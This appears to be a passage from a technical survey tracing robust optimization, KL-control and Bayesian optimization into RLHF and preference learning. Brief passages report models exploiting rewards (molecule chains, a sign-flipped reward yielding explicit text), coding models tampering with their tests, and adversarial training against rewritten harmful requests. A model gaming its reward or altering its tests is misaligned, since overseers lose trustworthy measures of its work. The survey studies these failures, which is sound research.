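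Robust optimization loses its guarantee of protection when it is applied to neural networks, because the search for the worst case is no longer exact. In a robust linear program with a convex uncertainty set, a solver can find the exact worst case. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks as $\delta$ varies, and a search that climbs uphill from a random starting point may stop at one that isn't the highest. A low loss at the changes it found therefore doesn't prove that no worse change exists, and engineers know only that the defence has survived the attacks they tried.

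Mådry's team had experimental reasons to trust the search.

In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks," Madry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to search for small changes to an image that most raised a model's loss. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. To justify training on the altered images, they also relied on a theorem that assumes a smooth loss and an exact worst case. Neither assumption held, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

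On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network classified 99.2 per cent of the images correctly, but only 6.4 per cent after a simple one-step attack. A network with adversarial training classified 98.8 per cent correctly without an attack and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, adversarial training gave 87.3 per cent without an attack, compared with 95.2 per cent for ordinary training, and 45.8 per cent under the strongest attack. The scores under attack are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them.

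### Why certificates did not scale

A certificate would restore the guarantee by proving that no allowed change can alter the network's answer. This is difficult to prove because a common type of artificial neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. For a given image and range of changes, some neurons' inputs could have either sign. Integer programming, another standard tool of operations research, represents each of these neurons with a yes-or-no variable, and three hundred of them allow about $10^{90}$ combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that exact methods still take exponential time.

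A convex relaxation takes less computation. It replaces the neuron's bent line with a convex region that contains it. If the input lies between −1 and 1, the usual region is a triangle. At an input of 0, the real neuron outputs 0, but the triangle includes every output from 0 to 0.5. This error carries into the next layer, where the relaxation adds more. After several layers, the verifier may be unable to rule out a wrong answer that the real network would never give.

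Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to find the best results that a large class of these relaxations could give on networks for MNIST and CIFAR. A large gap remained between the changes that verifiers could prove harmless and those that attacks could exploit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) exceeded the limit of that class by using a tighter relaxation of each neuron, but notes that the tightest relaxation of a whole network is as hard to compute as the exact answer.

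Language models are far larger than these networks, so a certificate for one would need a faster proof. It would also need a definition of the allowed changes to the input. An engineer can limit how much each pixel in an image changes, but no comparable number describes how much a sentence can change before it becomes a different request.

### Groups in a network that fits everything

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied the max-min rule to groups of training examples. One test used images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background can do well on average and still misclassify many of the waterbirds on land.

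*Group distributionally robust optimization* minimizes the average loss of the group with the highest average loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so those groups count more in training. The weights act much like the Lagrange multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning, which rises while the policy violates its constraint.

The method can fail when a large network classifies every training example correctly with near-certainty. Every group's loss, including the worst group's, is then close to zero, so changing the weights makes almost no difference. The errors on rare groups appear only in new images.

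The remedy was strong *regularization*, which means keeping the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues did this with a large penalty on the size of the parameters or by stopping training early. Besides the birds, they tested hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), where blond men are rare, and whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI), where words such as "never" are a misleading clue. These are the accuracies on new examples from the worst group, in per cent:

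| Objective and training | Birds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard training | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Worst-group loss, standard training | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues say that the worst-group objective made no difference under standard training. Their results support this for CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds the objective raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Early stopping alone did harm, because when a network minimizes average loss and can't fit every example, its errors fall first on the rare group. Combining early stopping with the worst-group objective worked on all three tasks, though average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary training stopped early.

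A simpler idea is to give rare groups a fixed extra weight. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always leads to the max-min solution, but Sagawa and colleagues constructed a non-convex example in which no fixed weights do. In a broader search over settings, weighting all groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent on the bird dataset, close to the adaptive method's 91.4 per cent. On MultiNLI it gave only 64.8 per cent, below ordinary training at 66.4 and well below the adaptive method at 77.7.

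### Groups of people with different preferences

A single reward model averages over the people whose choices it learns from. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two simulated groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second group fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

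Chakraborty and colleagues instead train one reward model per group. An algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models, and repeats until the assignments settle. During reinforcement learning, each update improves the language model for whichever group currently scores lowest. They took this objective from the egalitarian rule in the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice, so it resembles robust optimization but does not mainly derive from it.

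They tested it on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate the users and judge the answers. In one pair of groups, the smaller group preferred the max-min model's answers to the original model's 60 per cent of the time. With a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one mixture, the figure was 45 per cent. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the max-min reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of users. A single reward model trained on equal numbers reached 52 per cent. The test also used only 50 prompts.

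Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought the worst-group objective into *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which tunes a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much more likely the policy $\pi$ makes it than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

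Here $\beta$ is a constant. If people preferred $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one.

Ramesh and colleagues minimize the largest average loss of any group, with adaptive weights like Sagawa's. Their method shares the abbreviation GRPO with group relative policy optimization, but the two are unrelated. The link to operations research is unusually clear because their convergence proof adapts a 2009 paper by Arkadi Nemirovski, who co-wrote *Robust Optimization*, and his colleagues. The proof needs a convex loss, which the method has if engineers train only the language model's last layer.

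In their main test, Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The robust version improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. However, each prompt included the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each, and no country had to accept a compromise. The weights set how much training effort each country got. Chakraborty's max-min model had to serve both groups with the same answers, which is a harder problem. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the max-min objective can be too conservative, and that it offers little when groups are equal in size and difficulty.

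### Preference data that may not match the users

Often nobody has recorded which group each judge belongs to. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore protect against every distribution of comparisons within a certain distance of the training data. One of their two methods measures that distance by KL divergence. In its practical form, it gives each comparison $i$ with loss $\ell_i$ a weight proportional to

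$$e^{\ell_i/\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means a more pessimistic method. With $\tau = 0.5$, a comparison with a loss of 1.0 gets about four times the weight of one with a loss of 0.3. The model then learns most from the choices that it predicts worst. Those may come from a neglected minority, but they may also be labelling errors, and the formula treats both alike.

For policies that depend on a weighted sum of fixed features, Xu and colleagues proved that the learned parameters approach the robust optimum as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. The error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Whether a better proof could close the gap is an open question.

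In a small experiment, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while the robust versions stayed stable. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered a multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks measure ability, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would suit a different population.

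Their other method uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Solving the resulting worst-case problem exactly is impractical for a language model, so they add a penalty to the ordinary loss instead. The theory behind this approximation requires the radius of the uncertainty set to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. That suits sampling error, which also shrinks with more data, but not the difference between users in two countries, which remains when a company collects more comparisons in one of them.

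Researchers also disagree about which part of the data belongs in the uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the mix of prompts vary. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets only the preference labels vary. It argues that engineers control how they collect prompts and responses, and that more data will reduce the uncertainty about these, while disagreement and error in the labels will remain. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) includes shifts in groups, prompts and preferences, each with its own radius. This avoids choosing one source of uncertainty but requires setting three radii instead of one.

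The reward model can also be the uncertain part. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the standard robust approach would address overoptimization: it would judge a policy by the worst plausible reward model near the learned one. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 2, give or take 1.5, and another has 1.5, give or take 0.2. Their worst cases are 0.5 and 1.3, so the second response ranks higher. Like Smith and Winkler's correction, this helps only if the set of plausible reward models is wider where the learned model is less reliable.

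### Prompts written by an attacker

Adversarial training of language models replaces small changes to pixels with rewritten prompts. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Mądry's formula and trains two language models, an attacker and a defender, against each other. For each harmful request in a data set, the attacker writes several variants. The method picks the variant that most increases the defender's probability of giving the bad response instead of the good one. The defender then trains on that variant with the DPO loss, the attacker trains to write more like it, and the process repeats.

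With Mistral-7B as the defender, a safety classifier flagged 5.88 per cent of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.12 per cent after ordinary DPO and 0.43 per cent after adversarial training. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 6.78 to 6.59. Wang and colleagues call the space of possible attacks "vast and unbounded", but the inner search covers only the few variants that the attacker wrote, so it is much weaker than the search over pixels. Automated red-teaming tries to widen such searches by looking for attacks that differ from one another.

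### Choosing the set of possibilities

If the set is too small, the model is left unprotected against cases outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 in a pixel's brightness, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger. Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups using misleading clues they already knew about. Their supplementary experiments suggest that roughly correct groups may be enough, but a clue that nobody has thought of gets no group at all. Ben-Tal and colleagues could limit responsibility to cases inside the set because engineers can often put realistic bounds on measurement error. A company that releases a language model to the public, however, remains responsible for users and requests that its training set did not cover.

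A set that is too large gives the worst case too much influence. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which studies how to distribute benefits using private data, points out that if one person has zero welfare, the max-min value is zero regardless of everyone else's welfare. Dividing users into ever smaller groups leads towards the same result.

Max-min can also impose a large loss on one group for a tiny gain to another. Suppose version C of the assistant scores 0.9 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority, while version D scores 0.4 and 0.31. Max-min picks D. An alternative is to minimize the largest *regret*, the gap between a group's score and the best score that any available version would give it. C's largest regret is 0.01 and D's is 0.5, so this rule picks C. The 2026 paper on Wasserstein regret applies the same idea to uncertain reward models, because judging a policy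 only by its worst reward can be too pessimistic.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) suggests making the worst case a constraint instead. The designer sets a floor for each group and maximizes total welfare subject to it. Suppose the company in the original example wants the minority to score at least 0.5 on average. An assistant that behaves like B in 60 per cent of conversations and like A in the rest meets this floor exactly, with an overall average of 0.779, between B's 0.745 and A's 0.83.

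Someone still has to choose the minimum acceptable result and decide who counts as a group. Robust optimization gives the best decision for a given uncertainty set, but people who agree on all the data can disagree about which set to use because they differ on what the company owes a minority. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats max-min as one ethical choice among several, alongside consensus, equal weighting and letting users choose. It asks researchers to report who defined the limits on a model and whether those limits suppress some populations more than others. It argues that in high-stakes uses the choice may need public participation or institutional approval, because good predictive performance alone can't justify it.

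## Staying close to a reference model, from KL control to RLHF

Robust optimization guards against a faulty measure by preparing for its worst case. RLHF has mostly relied on a simpler precaution, penalizing the language model for moving away from the reference model, as measured by the KL divergence between the two. The idea comes from control theory, where Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov developed it in the mid-2000s because it made hard control problems easy to solve.

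### The price of control

In optimal control, the best action depends on its consequences, which depend in turn on later actions. The usual method assigns every state a *cost-to-go*, the lowest expected total cost from that state onward. Computing these values normally requires searching through the actions in every state many times, because each state's cost-to-go depends on those of the states that can follow it.

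Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, removed the search by redefining an action. Instead of choosing "left" or "right", the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. It starts from the *passive dynamics* $p$, the probabilities with which the system would move if nobody intervened, and pays for replacing them with $u$. Each step costs

$$q(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(u(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x)\big)$$

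where $q(x)$ is the cost of being in state $x$. The controller can't use a transition that never happens under the passive dynamics, because the divergence would be infinite.

In Todorov's simplest example, a coin costs 1 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Left alone, a fair coin costs 0.5 on average. A controller could prevent heads entirely, but the divergence cost would then be $\log 2$, or 0.69. The best choice is to lower the chance of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38.

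For longer problems, write $v(x)$ for the cost-to-go and let $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$. Todorov proved that the best probabilities are proportional to $p(x'|x)\,z(x')$, and that

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\, z(x')$$

This equation is linear in $z$ and involves no search over actions. Suppose a sheep outside its pen has a 50% chance each minute of wandering back in, and every minute outside costs 1. A dog can change that chance, which incurs the KL cost. Inside the pen the cost-to-go is zero, so $z = 1$. Outside, $z = e^{-1}(0.5 + 0.5z)$, which gives $z \approx 0.225$ and a cost-to-go of 1.49. The dog should raise the sheep's chance of going in each minute to 0.82. Doing nothing would cost 2 on average, and driving the sheep in for certain would cost 1.69.

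Larger problems have more unknowns, but the equations stay linear. Todorov used them to find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, about five times as fast as with dynamic programming, the standard method.

Kappen had already found a similar shortcut for systems that move continuously under random noise, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005). It relies on a logarithmic transformation that goes back to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. The shortcut penalizes control heavily in directions where noise hardly moves the system and lightly where noise moves it a lot. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) expressed the general solution as a probability for each path the system might follow. This is the path's probability if the system were left alone, multiplied by the exponential of minus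 the path's cost and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

### From melodies to dialogue

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) cited Kappen and Todorov and applied KL control to neural networks that write sequences. One network had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but its melodies wandered and often got stuck on a single note. The researchers rewarded it for following rules of melody and penalized it for diverging from a frozen copy of the original network, which took the place of the passive dynamics.

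The substitution changed what the penalty represents. In a mechanical system with Gaussian noise, the divergence equals the usual engineering measure of control energy, but a neural network uses no more energy to write an unusual note than a common one. The penalty instead protected what the network had learned from real songs, which Jaques and colleagues needed because they considered their rules an incomplete measure of good music.

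Before tuning, 63 per cent of the notes were in excessively repeated passages. Afterwards almost none were. In the two better versions of the method, the share of notes in a recurring motif rose from 6 to about 75 per cent. Listeners also preferred the tuned melodies. But one of those two versions only added the log-probability of each note under the original network to the reward, without the rest of the KL term, and listeners liked its melodies about as much as those from the best version derived from KL control. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for staying near a trained network than for the KL penalty in particular.

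The second experiment used a network that writes molecules as strings of characters. The share of valid molecules rose from 30 to 36 per cent, but a drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Despite the KL penalty, the network also learned to exploit the reward, for example by writing endless chains of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties for these exploits by hand.

Two years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) used the penalty to train chatbots on people's reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the conversation. The chatbots learned from recorded chats and could not try out new replies during training. Chatbots trained this way tend to overrate replies that are rare in their data, because they cannot test those replies and correct the error.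 Penalizing divergence from a pretrained model kept the chatbots near replies for which they had evidence.

### The first RLHF work on language models

OpenAI's researchers faced a similar problem when their reward model had to score unfamiliar text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) write in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they follow both papers by Jaques in using a KL constraint. Every step from Kappen and Todorov to RLHF is therefore supported by a citation, which is the strongest kind of evidence for borrowing.

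Ziegler and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to $\beta$ times the model's KL divergence from the reference model. They used the penalty to keep the responses varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. They also relied on it for coherence, which was part of the task, because they asked the judges only about style. When they left the penalty out in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

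An accident showed that the penalty does little to correct a wrong reward. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the penalty, but in a way that kept the model close to natural language. The judges had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

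### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

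Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It has the same form as Kappen's product, with a reward in place of a negative cost. If engineers also penalize harm, they replace $r$ with the reward minus the penalty.

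Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.01, and its reward is 5 points higher than every other response's. With $\beta = 1$, its weight is $0.01 \times e^5 \approx 1.48$ against 0.99 for the rest, so its probability rises to 0.60. With $\beta = 5$, its weight is $0.01 \times e \approx 0.027$, so its probability is also about 0.027. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

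Kappen's observation about noise also applies here. When the reference model gives two words substantial probability, shifting the balance between them adds little to the divergence. Raising a word's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.09, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 adds 2.76. The penalty is therefore fairly small when a model changes its tone, but large when it breaks rules of grammar that the reference model almost always follows.

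### What happened to the guarantee

Todorov's method requires that the control cost be a KL divergence and that the controller be able to cause the same transitions as the noise. He considered the second condition a significant limitation for physical systems, because a gust of wind can push an aircraft in ways that its controls can't. Language models meet it easily, since the policy and the reference model share a vocabulary and the policy can in principle give each word any probability.

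For a language model, the linear equation has too many unknowns to solve, because it has one for every state and every unfinished text is a state. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 24-token continuations with about 50,000 possible tokens at each position, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ continuations. With that many, nobody can compute $Z$ exactly either.

Engineers therefore use reinforcement learning to approach an optimum that they can write down but not calculate. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close this method comes in a test where the reward was known. They estimated the optimal reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, the tuned model was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, good continuations were so rare that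 estimating the optimum took too many samples to be practical.

The formula still describes the optimal policy exactly for language models, but KL control's practical method for computing that policy did not carry over.

The theory can still suggest better algorithms. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) objected that PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, handles the KL divergence in an ad hoc way. They used the exact relation between an optimal policy and the value of each next token, and trained the policy by predicting those values. On summarization and dialogue with a one-billion-parameter model, their method matched PPO on the penalized reward, and a language model acting as judge preferred its responses to PPO's. They also proved that the method's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO, so PPO was closer to the theory than it appeared.

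### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a use for the formula that doesn't require computing $Z$. They read it backwards, as a statement about which reward would make a given policy optimal:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Two responses to the same prompt have the same $Z$, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. This leaves only the first term of each reward, which is the DPO score that Ramesh and colleagues built on. Engineers can compute this score for any response, so they can fit the language model directly to the recorded choices without reinforcement learning.

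In the earlier example, the inversion recovers the reward gap from the policy. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the favoured response rose from 0.01 to 0.60, a log ratio of 4.09. The combined probability of all the others fell from 0.99 to 0.40, a log ratio of −0.91. The difference between the two log ratios is 5, the reward gap that produced the policy.

In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the method controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO and did at least as well on summarization and dialogue. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

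The method does not solve the problem of unfamiliar responses. Any policy is optimal for the reward that the inverted formula assigns to it, so being optimal in this sense does not make a policy good. The comparisons determine that implicit reward only for responses that people have seen, and for other responses the network has to extrapolate, as an ordinary reward model does. The standard method also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it never samples new responses whose faults people could correct.

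### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate that posterior.

Korbak and colleagues start from a fault in plain reward maximization. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. A model asked to name a cat would suggest the same name every time, even if its reward model captured human taste perfectly. They argue that this collapse is separate from reward hacking and that a better reward model wouldn't fix it. The prior prevents it, because a posterior normally keeps some probability on every response that has nonzero probability under the prior.

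The Bayesian interpretation also separates choosing the target distribution from reaching it. If a company wants a model that never swears but otherwise behaves as before, the target is the reference distribution with every response that contains a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Engineers can sample from this target without training the model, by discarding each response that contains a swear word and drawing another.

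Korbak and colleagues concluded that RLHF succeeds more because of the KL term than because of reward maximization. They argued that reinforcement learning without the term leads to collapse, whereas other methods that minimize a divergence from the target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning.

The two readings share their mathematics, as control theorists had already noticed. Todorov pointed out that the probability of a path under optimal control is also a posterior, with the passive dynamics as the prior. But the readings explain different parts of the practice. The control reading, in which $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence is penalized, makes sense of Ziegler and colleagues' decision to adjust $\beta$ during training until the divergence reached a chosen target. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much a point of reward should count as evidence, and Korbak and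 colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on such settings. The Bayesian reading does explain why the reference model should shape the final policy, because the reference model contains knowledge of language that the reward doesn't measure.

Both readings describe the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. For this reason, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that the Bayesian result is only suggestive. It also expresses doubt that the result holds when engineers limit the divergence by stopping early instead of penalizing it. However, Gao and colleagues found that the two methods had about the same effect on true quality.

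### Errors that the penalty does not catch

The penalty is supposed to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that its success depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

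Suppose the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, with a $1/t^2$ chance that a response scores above $t$. A new policy writes responses that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. The reference model wrote such responses one time in a million, so the new policy's KL divergence from it is only about 0.08. If the policy instead writes responses that score above a million, one time in 100,000, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence drops to about 0.00015. The penalty almost disappears, and if the high scores are all errors, the responses are no better than before. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, either policy would have a divergence of about 10.

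By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error has light tails and is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, reducing $\beta$ can make the optimal policy arbitrarily good. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer.

They then examined two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores but found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and training may not find them. But since the errors are unlikely to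 be independent, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain RLHF's success.

Another objection is that the penalty compares the probabilities of actions, while people care about where those actions lead. If an agent's reference model would wipe a disk one time in a hundred, a policy that always wipes it adds only 4.6 nats to the divergence, no matter what was on the disk. Kwa and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Laidlaw and others to compare how often the two policies visit each state instead. They note that KL divergence between those visit frequencies also fails when errors are heavy-tailed.

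Another option is to reverse the order of the two distributions in the divergence. If the target splits its probability evenly between two good answers, a policy that gives only one of them has a divergence of 0.69 from the target. With the order reversed, the divergence is infinite, so training has to keep both answers. Korbak and colleagues report that a method based on this reversed divergence performs about as well as RLHF with the usual penalty. None of these methods protects against a bad target, because the reward helps define the target.

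### Recipes without a penalty

Reasoning models learn largely from tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that many recipes for training these models dropped the KL penalty to help them learn, and argues that rewards from such checks are much less prone to overoptimization than those from a reward model. A pass-or-fail reward is also bounded, which rules out the extreme scores in Kwa's theorem. Ordinary reward hacking is still possible, and some coding models have done it by tampering with their tests.

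The KL penalty can stop a model from learning a correct solution that the reference model rarely finds. Suppose the reference model finds it once in a million attempts, and success earns a reward of 1. The optimal policy would produce it only 2 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, but 99.8 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.05$, so a small change in $\beta$ can decide whether the model learns the solution. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) argues for relaxing the penalty only on "critical tokens", those with a large effect on the final answer. The evidence is small-scale and comes from GPT-2 learning to add numbers with more digits than it had practised on.

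Developers who publish their recipes continued in this direction in 2026. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and his colleagues tested a small penalty on TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero. These are open models, and their recipes may differ from those of the strongest closed ones.

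This success counts against Korbak's claim that the KL term is mainly responsible for the results, at least where a program can check the answer. Variety also matters less in solving a mathematics problem than in a conversation.

Developers still limit how far a model moves, but they measure the distance from the copy that writes its training responses. In large training runs, this copy is separate from the one that learns, and the two drift apart. In TMax, this drift caused instability in tasks longer than about ten turns but not in tasks shorter than five. Newer methods ignore tokens on which the two copies differ too much. This keeps the training signal reliable, but it doesn't keep the model near its original behaviour.

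A model trained with reinforcement learning tends to stay somewhat close to the original even without a penalty. Lambert cites a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one with a low KL divergence from the original model. The divergence also predicted how much of its earlier skills the model lost. They attribute the low divergence to training on the model's own responses, since this can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes.

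## Bayesian optimization and the choice of what to ask

A KL penalty limits the damage that a faulty reward model can do. Engineers can also try to improve the reward model by choosing carefully which human judgments to collect, since each one takes time and money. Bayesian optimization was designed for choosing tests under such constraints.

### Choosing the next test

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) describes the method as a loop. The algorithm uses the surrogate model's predictions to score every candidate test with an *acquisition function*, runs the test with the highest score and refits the surrogate with the new result. The acquisition function takes little computation, so the algorithm can search it thoroughly before running a real test.

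The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. An ordinary fitted curve gives one value for each input, but a Gaussian process gives a bell curve of plausible values, with a mean and a standard deviation. It assumes that similar inputs have similar results. In its simplest form, the correlation between the results at inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|x - x'\|^2}$$

which is 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The standard deviation is therefore small near inputs that somebody has already tested and large far away from them.

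Suppose a baker is tuning oven temperature and baking time, and the best loaf so far scored 7 out of 10. The surrogate predicts a score of 7.2 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 6.5 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 2. A has an 84 per cent chance of beating the best loaf and B only 40 per cent, so a rule that Harold Kushner suggested in 1964, to maximize the probability of improvement, picks A. Jonas Močkus and colleagues proposed in 1978 to count the size of the improvement as well. If $f^+$ is the best result so far, the *expected improvement* is

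$$\mathrm{EI} = (\mu - f^+)\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma\,\phi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu - f^+}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. This gives 0.22 for A and 0.57 for B. The baker should try B, which will probably be worse but might be much better.

### From ratings to comparisons

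Brochu and his co-authors wanted to optimize things that only a person can judge, such as the look of an animation. People's ratings drift over time and differ from one person to the next, and comparisons are more reliable. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown in 2005 how to fit a Gaussian process to comparisons. In their model, every option has a hidden value $f$. A person perceives that value with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and picks whichever option seems better, so

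$$P(r \text{ beats } c) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(r) - f(c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry formula, so this is a reward model with a Gaussian process instead of a neural network.

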